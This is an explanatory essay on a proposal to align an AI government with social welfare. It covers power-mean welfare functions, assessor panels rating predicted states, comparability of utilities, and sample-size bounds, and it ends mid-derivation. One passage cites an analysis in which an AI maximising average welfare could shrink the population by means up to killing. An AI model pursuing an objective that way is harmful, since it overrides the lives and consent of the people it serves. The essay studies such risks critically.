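# Collecting a society's feedback on predicted states to align AI with its welfare

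## The welfare of a predicted state and why it cannot be computed exactly

AI alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Early work often focused on systems that would learn and carry out a single person's wishes. When a system's choices affect a whole population, someone has to decide whose wishes count and how to weigh them. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call the narrower task direct alignment and the wider one social alignment, in which a system pursues goals consistent with those of society and everyone's welfare counts. For example, if a recommendation algorithm increases engagement as the platform's owner wanted but also increases political polarisation, it is directly aligned but socially misaligned.

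Collecting a society's feedback on predicted states is one proposal for reaching social alignment. Before an AI acts, people judge the futures that its possible actions may bring about, and the AI then takes the action whose futures they judge best. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) gives a precise version of this proposal, using the setting of tax rates and public spending as its example. A parliament makes educated guesses about these because its few members cannot take in all the economic data and pleas from citizens. In the slides for their conference talk, Berdoz and Wattenhofer reduce the job of government to predicting what each course of action would do to society and then selecting the one that maximises social welfare.

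They also want to establish that the AI is aligned before anyone gives it power. Under most existing tests, engineers call a system aligned until someone catches it misbehaving. That is too late for a government, because the harm from one bad decision may outweigh the benefits of all the good ones. Establishing alignment in advance requires a definition of alignment that someone can measure, and the definition starts from a few terms.

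### States, actions and utilities

Suppose the government of a country of 10 million people must choose one of ten tax-and-spending plans. Each plan is an action. A state is a full description of the country's people and their surroundings at one time, including prices, hospital queues, the condition of the roads, and each person's income. There are ten actions but, for practical purposes, infinitely many possible states.

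A world model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action. Suppose one plan raises sales tax to pay for hospitals. The model might give a probability of 0.6 to a state with more expensive groceries and short waiting lists, and 0.4 to a state with more expensive groceries and unchanged waiting lists. Both are predicted states, meaning they may follow from the action but have not happened. The model could be based on expert knowledge, data, rules of thumb or a mixture of these. Berdoz and Wattenhofer require only that it produce probabilities.

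Utility is a number that measures how good a state is for one person, according to that person's own preferences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the short-queue state might have a utility of 0.8 for a patient waiting for an operation and 0.4 for a healthy shopkeeper. A person's utility function assigns such a number to every possible state, and the list of all 10 million utility functions is the country's utility profile. This section assumes that the patient's 0.8 and the shopkeeper's 0.4 can be meaningfully compared, though whether they can is a hard question.

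### From ten million utilities to one number

To compare plans, the government needs one number per state rather than 10 million. A social welfare function is a rule that produces this number. The simplest rule is to take the average of everybody's utility in the state.

The average has a well-known blind spot. If everyone in the country has a utility of 0.5, the average is 0.5. If half the people have 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the average is also 0.5. Anyone who thinks the equal state better needs another rule, and the power mean supplies a whole family of them. For a society of N people, with u_i(s) the utility of person i in state s,

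$$W_q(s)=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i(s)^q\right)^{1/q}$$

The parameter q sets how much weight the worse-off get. At q = 1 the formula is the average, which philosophers call the utilitarian rule. At q = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so W is defined as its limit, the geometric mean (the N-th root of the product of all utilities), also known as Nash welfare. As q goes to minus infinity, W becomes the utility of the worst-off person, the egalitarian or Rawlsian rule. The equal state scores 0.5 under all three rules, while the divided state scores 0.5 at q = 1, 0.3 at q = 0 and 0.1 at minus infinity. At q = plus infinity, only the best-off person counts. *Optimal Voting* (2026), which uses the same family of formulas to compare voting rules, includes that case mainly for completeness, as an example of unfairness.

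Why this family and not some other? Berdoz and Wattenhofer build on results in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one. They impose five conditions on the way a society ranks states:

- The rule gives a ranking whatever utilities people have.
- The ranking does not change when the utilities change in ways that carry no real information.
- The ranking of two states does not depend on a third.
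- If everyone is better off in one state than in another, that state ranks higher.
- Swapping the names of the people makes no difference.

Except in ties, any rule that meets these conditions must follow some function of people's utilities alone. Under a few further technical assumptions, the power mean family includes every candidate function. Which values of q remain possible depends on how far we can compare different people's utilities.

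Not everyone accepts that a society has a complete ranking. Korinek and Balwit treat the welfare function as an idealised benchmark. It may leave out things that people care about besides outcomes, such as duties and rights, and a bad one does harm even when imposed with the best intentions. They would have AI systems follow only the social preferences that people broadly agree on, for instance that saving lives is good. This standard is safer, but it would leave most of the ten budget plans unranked because people disagree about taxes.

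### The social Markov decision process

A government's choice this year shapes the choices it will have next year. The standard mathematical model for such chains of decisions is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

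In most uses of the model, an engineer writes the reward by hand. Berdoz and Wattenhofer replace it with social welfare and call the result a social Markov decision process. The reward of taking action a in state s is the expected welfare of the state that follows:

$$r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[W_q(s')\big]$$

Here s′ is the next state and p is the true probability of reaching it. For the hospital plan, the reward is 0.6 times the welfare of the short-queue state plus 0.4 times the welfare of the long-queue state.

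Later welfare counts for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies welfare once for each step into the future. For a policy π, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state, the expected future discounted social welfare from the state s onwards is

$$\mathcal{W}^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,W_q(s_{t+1})\right]$$

By their definition, an agent is aligned if and only if it always takes actions that maximise this quantity, which includes welfare beyond the coming year. For example, with γ = 0.9, a plan that gives a welfare of 0.7 in the first year and 0.5 in every later year is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.2. A plan that gives 0.55 every year is worth 0.55 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.5, so an aligned agent chooses it over the first plan, despite its lower welfare in the first year.

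Berdoz and Wattenhofer show that this sum equals the value function of an ordinary Markov decision process, so decades of results on planning apply to it. Their definition of alignment is very strict, because it excludes an agent that falls even slightly short of the maximum. They therefore use a weaker notion, the probably approximately aligned policy, whose expected long-run welfare is, with high probability, within a set tolerance of the best possible. They prove that such policies exist if the world model is accurate enough.

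### What the exact number would require

Even if the world model is perfect and the government knows the exact probability of every state that each plan could lead to, it still has to calculate the welfare W of each state. The formula for W contains the utility of every member of society in that state, so an exact calculation needs all 10 million utilities. Without assumptions about the shape of the utilities, the only way to get them is to ask everybody about that state.

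The government also cannot collect people's judgments once and reuse them, because a utility function covers infinitely many states and each new prediction produces states that no one has judged before. Waiting to see how people feel once the state has arrived would not solve the problem. To learn an action's reward by experience, the government would have to take the action many times and observe the results, which is expensive for tax policy and unthinkable for some decisions.

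Computing welfare exactly requires everyone's answer for every q, except in lucky cases, but how wrong a partial count can be depends on the rule and on how the respondents were selected. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1 in a society of 10 million people. If all but one person answer, the average is known to within one ten-millionth, so the uncertainty is negligible. If a million people do not answer, the average could lie anywhere in a band 0.1 wide. If only a thousand answer, and nothing is known about how they were selected, the band covers 0.9999 of the scale. Under the worst-off rule, even one missing answer can cause a large error, because that person may be the one whose utility is near zero.

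Assumptions about people's utilities can substitute for asking them to judge every outcome. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an outcome. Once everyone's weights are known, one can calculate the average utility of an outcome that nobody has judged. The result is only as good as the assumption about the features.

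### An estimate from a panel of assessors

Berdoz and Wattenhofer make no assumption of that sort. They accept an estimate instead. An assessor is a person who reports a utility for predicted states, and the procedure runs as follows. Draw n assessors at random from the population. For each action, draw K predicted states from an approximate world model, since the true probabilities are unknown. Ask every assessor for a utility for every one of those states. Apply the welfare function to the n answers for each state, as if the panel were the whole society, and then average the K results:

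$$\hat r(s,a)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}W_q(s^k;\,I_n)$$

Here s¹ to s^K are the sampled states and I_n is the panel. The estimate can be wrong because the panel differs from the society, because the K sampled states are unrepresentative by chance, or because the world model's probabilities are inaccurate.

The calculation can be done by hand for a village of five people. One of them, Eva, owns most of the land. The village can either raise the land tax to build a clinic or spend the money it has on repairing the road. Each action leads to one of two equally likely states, and only the next state matters.

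| | Clinic, fully staffed | Clinic, short of staff | Road, trade grows | Road, trade stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Carla | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Dan | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Eva | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

If the welfare function is the average, the clinic's exact expected welfare is half of 0.70 plus half of 0.50, or 0.60. The road's is 0.55, so an aligned agent builds the clinic.

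Suppose the panel consists of Carla and Eva, and the sample of two states per action happens to contain each state once. Their averages for the clinic are 0.55 and 0.35, which gives an estimate of 0.45. For the road they are 0.65 and 0.50, which gives 0.575. The agent therefore repairs the road, and the village loses 0.05 of expected welfare. Of the ten possible panels of two, the six without Eva favour the clinic and the four with her favour the road. Averaging the estimates from all ten panels gives the exact figures, so the method is unbiased at q = 1, but with only two assessors it is very noisy.

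Sampling the states also adds noise. Two draws from two equally likely states give the same state twice half the time. If both draws for the clinic give the short-staffed version, the clinic's estimate is 0.50 even when all five villagers answer, and the road again ranks first at 0.55.

The choice of q matters as much as the sampling. The clinic's exact expected welfare is about 0.53 under the geometric mean and 0.20 under the worst-off rule, while the road's is about 0.54 and 0.45. Both rules therefore rank the road above the clinic, the opposite of the ranking under the average, even with every utility known and everyone included. Sampling adds a further error under the worst-off rule, where any panel of two without Eva gives the clinic an estimate of 0.5 or higher, against a true value of 0.2.

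The order of the steps also matters, except at q = 1. The estimator computes welfare within each state and then averages over states. For the road under the worst-off rule, welfare is 0.5 in one state and 0.4 in the other, so the average is 0.45. Computing each person's expected utility first and then taking the lowest would give 0.50, because different people are worst off in the two states. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's reward uses the first order, so it depends on how badly off the worst-off person will turn out to be, whoever that is, rather than on whose prospects look worst beforehand.

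Suppose, for illustration, that the government of the country of 10 million samples 100 predicted states for each of its ten plans. Computing the exact welfare of those 1,000 states would require 10 billion answers. A panel of 1,000 assessors would reduce this to 1 million, but each assessor would still have to judge 1,000 states, which would take nearly 17 hours at a minute per state. These figures cover only one step into the future. The definition of alignment also includes the years after that, and every predicted state branches into more.

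Developers already collect human judgments on a large scale to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, hired annotators read two outputs of a language model and mark the better one. The developer pools these comparisons and trains the model to produce text that annotators would prefer. The annotators judge a text rather than a future in which they would have to live, and they need not come from the population that the system will affect. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that pooling also avoids the question of how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) observe in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the standard methods assume one preference model for everybody, so it is unclear whether they satisfy users even on average. Berdoz and Wattenhofer include that average, or another power mean, in their definition of welfare.

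### What the framework assumes

Several simplifications hold the construction together:

- The population is fixed. The same people make up the society now and at every later time.
- Each person's utility function is fixed, and a given number keeps its meaning over time.
- Utilities lie between a lowest and a highest value. The lowest is normally above zero, since one zero would drag the geometric mean of the whole country to zero.
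- Each person can rank any two states, without cycles or sudden jumps, so that a utility function exists.
- People's utilities are comparable to the degree that the chosen q requires.
- One welfare function and one discount factor apply throughout.
- The next state depends only on the current state and the action.
- Assessors can observe and evaluate the entire state.

The estimator depends on honest reports. Berdoz and Wattenhofer describe incentive compatibility, the property that nobody gains by misreporting, but do not include it in their five conditions. Eva, who knows what the clinic would cost her, could therefore report zeros.

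As of October 2026, no paper seems to directly extend or criticise the framework. Berdoz still lists safety guarantees for AI-run governments among his research topics, along with "digital twins" that hold a person's political opinions. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026), which he led and Wattenhofer supervised, is part of the work on opinions. Other researchers' work is relevant to several of the framework's assumptions.

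Assuming a fixed population is more restrictive than it may appear. A budget with generous child benefits changes how many people there will be, and the framework cannot account for the utilities of people who exist under one plan but not another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic analysis of advanced AI and existential risk, shows why this matters if an AI can influence population size. An AI that maximises total welfare values additional people, while one that maximises average welfare prefers a small population and could pursue it by means ranging from birth control policies to killing. Assuming a fixed population hides this conflict because total and average welfare then always rank states the same way.

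The single discount factor is easier to relax. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) covers a decision process in which an AI agent serves several people, and social welfare is the sum of their payoffs, each discounted at that person's own rate. A pensioner and a student can then disagree about a pension reform even if they agree on how good each year would be. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's framework cannot represent that disagreement, because it combines individual utilities into a single welfare number for the society before discounting.

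In *Policy Aggregation*, from the same 2024 conference, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia also start from many people with different rewards in one Markov decision process, but they reject summing utilities. They object that doubling one person's reward numbers can change which policy maximises the sum, even though that person's preferences are the same. They instead use voting rules that need only each person's ranking of policies. This avoids comparing utilities between people but loses information about how strongly they feel. The loss doesn't change the result in the village, where three of the five people prefer the clinic and its average utility is also higher, at 0.60 against 0.55 for the road. But if Eva's utility were 0.3 higher in both road states, the road would have the higher average, at 0.61, while the clinic would still win a vote by three to two.

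Berdoz and Wattenhofer concede two of the weak points. They acknowledge that people's preferences change, and they see no clear way to model how or include this in the analysis. They also list as a practical limitation that assessors must take in the entire state. In the village that means knowing whether the clinic has staff, but in a country of 10 million it would mean knowing how things stand for everyone, and a real assessor will see a summary written by someone else.

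## What a reported utility measures and whether two people's can be compared

In the village, Carla's utility is 0.8 for the fully staffed clinic and 0.6 for the road with growing trade, so she prefers the clinic. If her utility is ordinal, the numbers mean nothing more, and 0.9 and 0.1 would describe her just as well. If it is cardinal, the relative sizes of the differences between her utilities also matter. As with temperature, the zero and the size of a unit are conventions, but one difference can still be twice another. Multiplying all her cardinal utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, therefore loses no information.

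If a person can consistently rank every pair of states, infinitely many utility functions represent that ranking equally correctly. Berdoz and Wattenhofer take this from a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu. They make everyone report utilities between the same minimum and maximum, but warn that a shared range does not make the numbers comparable. People have to fit their utilities into the range, and each person may do this differently.

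Changing the scale of one person's reported utilities can change which state has the higher sum. Suppose A reports 0.9 for state X and 0.5 for state Y, while B reports 0.2 for X and 0.5 for Y. The sum is 1.1 for X and 1.0 for Y, so X wins. Doubling B's numbers to 0.4 and 1.0 preserves B's preferences and the relative sizes of B's gains and losses, but the sum now favours Y by 1.5 to 1.3. If nothing in the world fixes the size of B's unit, there is no fact about which state is better for the two of them together. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia refused to sum utilities for this reason.

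### Levels of comparability

Social choice theorists classify utilities by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they contain. The fewer such changes there are, the more information the numbers contain, and the more welfare functions a society can use. The examples in the table come from the village.

| What is comparable | Harmless changes | A statement that makes sense | Welfare functions allowed |
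|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, ordinal utilities | Any change that keeps each person's own order | Eva prefers the road to the clinic | None |
| Nothing, cardinal utilities | Each person's numbers stretch and shift separately | Ana gains as much from 0.5 to 0.7 as from 0.7 to 0.9 | None |
| Levels | Everyone's numbers go through the same order-keeping change | With the clinic short of staff, Eva is worse off than Ana | Worst-off or best-off person (q = ±∞) |
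| Units | Everyone's numbers stretch equally but shift separately | The staffed clinic gives Ana more than it costs Eva | Average (q = 1) |
| Levels and units (full) | Everyone's numbers stretch and shift equally | Eva is worse off than Ana, and Ana gains more than Eva loses | Average, worst-off or best-off |
| Ratios | Everyone's numbers stretch equally, with no shift | With the clinic short of staff, Ana is seven times as well off as Eva | Every power mean |

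Berdoz and Wattenhofer credit this mapping to a 1980 paper by Kevin Roberts. Every row comes from the same test, which rules out a welfare function if any of the harmless changes alters its ranking of states.

If nothing about people's utilities can be compared, no function remains. This is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which A and B can illustrate. For brevity, assume that society's ranking depends only on the utilities. We can rescale and shift A's utilities so that X goes from 0.9 to 0.5 and Y from 0.5 to 0.2, and B's so that X goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and Y from 0.5 to 0.9. These changes don't alter what either person's utilities mean, so the ranking must stay the same. But X now has the utilities Y had before, and Y has the ones X had, with A's and B's swapped. A rule that ignores names and ranked X first would now have to rank Y first, which contradicts the requirement that the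 ranking stay the same. The rule must therefore rank X and Y as tied, and the same reasoning forces a tie whenever A and B disagree.

Treating every disagreement as a tie leads to a contradiction. If a state Z is slightly worse than X for both people, with utilities of 0.8 and 0.1, then A prefers Z to Y and B prefers Y to Z, so Y and Z tie. X and Y also tie, so X and Z must tie, even though both people prefer X.

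Arrow's own version does not assume that names are irrelevant. It shows that with three or more states, a rule that uses only people's rankings and meets the other conditions must copy one person's ranking, whatever everyone else wants. Cardinal utilities do not help, because the argument only stretches and shifts each person's utilities. Voting rules avoid this result by letting the ranking of two states depend on a third.

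The example also explains the other rows:

- **Levels.** A common change could leave 0.2 and 0.5 alone and pull 0.9 down to 0.6. The sum for X falls from 1.1 to 0.8, below Y's 1.0, so the average fails. The lowest number stays the lowest, so the worst-off rule passes.
- **Units.** Going from X to Y costs A 0.4 and gives B 0.3. Separate shifts leave both figures alone and a common stretch changes them in proportion, so the average passes. The worst-off rule fails: adding 0.4 to B's numbers lifts the minimum in X from 0.2 to 0.6, above Y's 0.5.
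- **Full comparability.** The average and the worst-off rule both pass. The geometric mean fails. It ranks Y above X at first (the products are 0.25 and 0.18), but after halving everyone's numbers and adding 0.5 it ranks X above Y (0.570 against 0.5625).
- **Ratios.** Multiplying everyone's utility by the same number multiplies every power mean by that number, so no ranking moves.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's five conditions are not quite enough for the rows on levels, full comparability and ratios. The median, for example, passes the test for levels, and a sum that counts the worst-off person twice passes the test for full comparability. Excluding them requires separability, the condition that people who are equally well off in two states do not affect how society ranks those states.

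The requirements in the table limit a government's choice of q more than the formula for the power mean suggests. The average needs only comparable units. Every other finite q, including the geometric mean, needs ratios, and therefore a zero that means the same thing for everyone. If only levels are comparable, only the worst-off and best-off rules remain. Berdoz and Wattenhofer leave both out of their proof that approximately aligned policies exist, so the proof gives no guarantee to a society that can compare only levels. They treat which kinds of comparison are actually possible as a philosophical question beyond their paper, though they note that it arises for every system that learns from human feedback.

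### Robbins, Harsanyi and Sen

Lionel Robbins made the classic argument that different people's utilities cannot be compared scientifically in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). An economist can observe what A and B each prefer and can ask them about it, but Robbins argued that neither observation nor introspection measures A's satisfaction against B's. People make such comparisons all the time, but in his view these are value judgments, and science cannot settle disputes about them. In a 1938 comment he retold the story of a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable, in effect multiplying his own utility numbers by ten. Robbins found the claim repugnant and held that people should count equally, but he did not think he could prove the Brahmin wrong.

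John Harsanyi's reply, in a 1955 article on cardinal welfare and interpersonal comparisons, has a mathematical part and a philosophical part. In the mathematical part, he proves that if every individual and society as a whole rank gambles by expected utility, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. This is a strong argument for q = 1 when every action is a gamble over states. But it does not determine the weights, which are what Robbins and the Brahmin disagree about.

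Harsanyi based the weights on imagination constrained by evidence. An observer compares two people by imagining being in each one's position, with that person's tastes, upbringing and body. If the two are alike in everything observable, assuming a hidden difference in their capacity for satisfaction is unjustified, as it would be in any other science. The comparison is therefore an empirical hypothesis, though an unusually hard one to test. The method works best for people who resemble each other, and the assessors in a country may not be similar enough for it to work well.

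Amartya Sen argued that people's utilities can be partly comparable. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) he let each person's unit vary within limits and accepted only the rankings that hold for every combination of units within those limits. We can conclude that burning Rome did more harm than good without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with the Romans' suffering. In the village, choosing the clinic over the road raises Ana, Ben and Carla's total expected utility by 0.8 and lowers Dan and Eva's by 0.55. By Sen's method, the clinic therefore ranks above the road as long as a point on Dan's and Eva's scales stands for less than 1.45 times as much welfare as a point on the others'. For A and B the limit is 1.33, which is why doubling B's numbers was enough to reverse the result.

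Sen's answer seems the most useful of the three for an AI that has to act on panel data. Nobody can compare people's utilities exactly, but his approach requires only limits on how they compare. It also identifies the decisions that are too close to settle within those limits. The drawback is that the AI will sometimes have no ranking to act on.

### Do people use the scale alike?

The claim that the average of people's reports ranks states by welfare rests on four premises:

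1. Everyone gives a higher number to a state that is better for them.
2. Equal steps on a person's scale stand for equal changes in that person's welfare.
3. A step on one person's scale stands for as much welfare as a step on anyone else's.
4. The welfare of a society is the average of its members' welfare.

People need not start from the same point. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's procedure the same assessors judge every state, so an assessor who always answers 0.2 too high raises every state's total equally. Differences in stretch do matter, but less than the example of A and B suggests. Let person i's report be a_i times their welfare plus a constant, and let Δ_i be the change in their welfare from one state to another. The change in the average report is then

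$$\bar a\,\bar\Delta+\operatorname{cov}(a_i,\Delta_i)$$

where the bars mark averages over the panel. If stretch has nothing to do with who gains and who loses, the covariance is zero and the average report moves in the right direction. The third premise is therefore stronger than the argument needs. Harm comes when, say, the people who spread their answers widely are also the ones who gain from a plan.

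Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured how people use a scale by asking questions that have the same true answer for everyone, as reported in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. Respondents used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate the darkness of a circle, the curviness of a line and the size of a region on an invented continent. They also rated short descriptions of a person's life, such as how well the person remembers things. The main sample was 3,358 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who answered 18 of these calibration questions and 33 questions about their own well-being.

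People who gave high numbers to circles, lines and maps also tended to give high numbers to their own lives, though the correlation was only 0.12. The correlation for how widely people spread their answers was also 0.12. Since a grey circle has nothing to do with anyone's happiness, even a weak correlation is evidence that people's habits in using the scale affect their reports of well-being. The correlations with the described lives were higher, at 0.39 and 0.46, but may be inflated because respondents were told to fill in the missing details from their own lives.

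Age, income, employment, marital status, education and religiousness all helped to predict how high people's calibration answers were and how widely they spread them. This makes the covariance less likely to be near zero, because who gains and who loses from tax and spending plans also depends on these traits. But Benjamin and colleagues found that scale use varied much more within groups than between them, and much of the within-group variation should cancel out in a large panel.

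Some people use only a few values on the scale, such as the ends and the middle. Barrington Leigh (2024) found that education predicts this habit, as does income to a lesser extent. He argues that the habit has led researchers to underestimate the effects of both on life satisfaction. In a panel, a modest improvement might not change such a person's answer.

### The dispute over happiness scales

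Even if everyone uses the scale in the same way, its steps may be unequal. Going from 8 to 9 might take a much larger improvement than going from 5 to 6. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) turns this possibility into a general objection to averaging. It concludes that answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" can establish which of two groups is happier on average only under conditions that are unlikely ever to hold.

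Bond and Lang gave the reason in an earlier working paper. In large samples, the two groups' distributions almost always cross, meaning that one group has more people near the top and also more near the bottom. Some change to the scale that keeps the answers in the same order will then reverse which group has the higher average. A and B's reports have this shape, since X has both the highest number (0.9) and the lowest (0.2), and compressing the top of the scale puts Y ahead. Assuming that happiness is normally distributed does not solve the problem, because switching to a lognormal distribution can reverse the finding unless the two groups' happiness has exactly equal variance.

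The companion paper *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* retested nine well-known findings, including the U-shaped relation between age and happiness and the effects of marriage, children and disability. None held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed or a choice of welfare function. Bond told Purdue University (2019) that people who tick the same broad category may differ in how intensely they feel, which the surveys cannot detect.

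The objection proves that a reversal is possible, but how much the scale must be distorted to cause one is an empirical question. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) studies this question. It explains that a reversal requires an effect that moves people up on one part of the scale and down on another, so that stretching one part can make the movement there outweigh the other. If the effect has the same direction all along the scale, no stretching can reverse it.

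For the revised version of the paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) measured how unequal the steps are. They asked people in Britain and the United States to space the points of a 0 to 10 life satisfaction scale as they had understood them when answering. They then divided the standard deviation of the gaps by the largest standard deviation possible, which gives 0 for equal steps and 1 if a single jump covers the whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average was 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their height in centimetres, gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24.

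They then reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60% of the estimates can change sign if the response scale can be changed in any way that preserves the order of answers, so Bond and Lang's worry is real. If distortions are limited to the size that people actually show, the share falls to about 25%, and it is close to zero among the main estimates that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Bond's worry about intensity within categories also looks minor, because coarse and fine-grained answers gave nearly identical results.

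The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. The income that would make up for losing a job varies substantially even under mild distortions. This is the more worrying result for an AI that ranks budget plans, because most plans improve some things and worsen others, and the ranking depends on how much each change counts. Rankings of options with similar totals are fragile in any case. If X gets a 9 and a 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and Y gets two 5s, unequal steps with a score of 0.04 can produce a tie if they fall in the right places. That score is less than a quarter of the average that Kaiser and Lepinteur found.

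One alternative is to rank states by the median report. A distortion of the scale that everyone shares cannot change this ranking. It requires only that people's levels of utility be comparable, but it gives no weight to how far below the middle the worse-off are, and it violates separability. Kaiser and Lepinteur's evidence concerns only people's present lives and the spacing of steps on the scale. Their paper deliberately sets aside whether one person's 6 means the same as another's.

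### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest way to put people on a common scale is to set each person's worst state to 0 and best state to 1, then add up the results. Economists call this relative utilitarianism. Doubling B's numbers then has no effect, because rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 undoes the doubling. But the method assumes that the distance from worst to best is the same amount of welfare for everyone. In the village, Dan's utilities differ by only 0.2 across the four states and Eva's by 0.6. Before rescaling, the clinic's expected loss to Dan is less than a quarter of its expected loss to Eva (0.1 against 0.45). Afterwards it is two thirds (0.5 against 0.75), though Dan hardly cares which plan the village chooses. Someone who thinks each person should have equal influence may accept this, but it is hard to accept as a measurement of welfare.

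Under this method, adding a state that nobody wants can also change how the other states rank. With only X and Y available, A and B each give 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other, so the two states tie. If a state that both rate at 0.1 is added, Y wins by 1.5 to 1.25. An AI that keeps generating new predicted states would keep changing people's ranges, and with them the ranking of states they had already judged.

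Calibration questions correct for scale use directly. Suppose the average respondent rates three circles 30, 50 and 70, and one assessor rates them 40, 50 and 60. She uses half as much of the scale, so when she gives a predicted state 55, the average respondent would have said 60. Benjamin and colleagues describe everyone in this way, with one number for the shift and one for the stretch. The method assumes that

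- one person's use of the scale is a straight-line transformation of another's,
- everyone perceives the same thing in a calibration question, apart from random error, and
- people rate circles and lives with the same habits, at least on average over many kinds of question.

The data offer some support for the adjustment. Straight lines fit well, and when respondents gave their height and weight both in ordinary units and as ratings from 0 to 100, the adjustment made the two kinds of answer agree more closely. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all kinds of question, so a general correction misses the rest. Nearly 90% of the variation in the stretch persisted over about seven weeks, so a standing panel might not need a new calibration for every decision.

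The correction barely changed how life satisfaction related to people's circumstances, but it changed several results for anxiety. Together with an allowance for random error, it cut the measured inequality of well-being by more than half. With few calibration questions, each individual's corrected number is biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and variances instead. This works for q = 1 but not for the worst-off rule, which depends on one person's number. The results are provisional, since The Unjournal's public review of the paper, *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), lists it as an interim version.

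Robbins's objection still applies even if calibration is perfect. Two people who give the same circle the same number may still differ in how much they suffer from the same illness. Calibration makes their use of numbers comparable, but comparing their feelings still requires assuming, as Harsanyi did, that people who use numbers alike feel alike.

Measuring preferences in a common unit, usually money, avoids ratings but assumes that the unit is worth the same to everyone. If Eva would pay 10,000 to stop the clinic and Ana, Ben and Carla would each pay 2,000 to have it, the totals favour Eva by 10,000 to 6,000. But Eva is rich, and 10,000 may mean less to her than 2,000 does to Ana, so the totals may not reflect welfare. Time is more evenly spread than money, because everyone's day has 24 hours, but an hour is worth more to a carer with two jobs than to a pensioner with few commitments.

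Utilities can also be measured from choices between gambles. Suppose A is indifferent between having state X for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of A's best state and a 10% chance of A's worst. A's utility for X is then 0.9. This gives cardinal utilities without relying on how anyone uses a rating scale, provided that people judge gambles by expected utility. But each person's best state still counts as 1 and their worst as 0, so comparing people still requires the assumption behind relative utilitarianism, that everyone's range is worth the same.

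Berdoz and Wattenhofer make no assumption about how utilities are distributed in the society. Sampling doesn't require one, because the average report of randomly drawn assessors is an unbiased estimate of the average report the whole society would give, whatever the distribution. But however many assessors there are, treating that average as the society's welfare requires assuming that people's units are comparable, or at least that differences in their units are unrelated to who gains and who loses.

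## How many people must be asked

Suppose the panel is drawn at random from the whole population, and everyone drawn takes part and answers truthfully. Real panels fall short of this because many people decline, but the ideal case shows how much error comes from sampling alone. The example is again the country of 10 million people, with utilities between 0.01 and 1. The government wants to estimate a state's welfare to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, which means that at most one in twenty of the panels it might draw would give an estimate further off than that.

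### The average

For average welfare, the panel size comes from the Hoeffding-Serfling inequality, which limits the chance that a panel's average is far from the population's. Let μ be the country's average utility in the state, x̄ the average among n assessors, and a and b the lowest and highest possible utilities. The derivation has five steps:

1. If the panel's average is too high by ε or more, then exp(λn(x̄ − μ)) is at least exp(λnε), for any positive number λ. The chance of this is at most the expected value of the first expression divided by the second (Markov's inequality).
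2. If the draws are independent, that expected value is a product of n factors, one per assessor. Because utilities lie between a and b, each factor is at most exp(λ²(b − a)²/8).
3. Choosing the λ that makes the result smallest gives exp(−2nε²/(b − a)²), which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963.
4. A panel never contains the same person twice, so the draws are not independent, but this makes the estimate better. If the first assessors have high utilities, the people who remain have a lower average, which pulls later draws back. Serfling used this in 1974 to tighten the bound. Bardenet and Maillard (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, improved his version for panels of more than half the population.
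5. The people left out are also a random sample, and the panel's average is too low exactly when theirs is too high. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use this to cover errors in the other direction, and then add the two chances.

The result, for a population of N and with m the smaller of n and N − n, is

$$P\big(|\bar x-\mu|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2n\varepsilon^2}{(1-\frac nN)(1+\frac1m)(b-a)^2}\right)$$

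Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives about 720 people.

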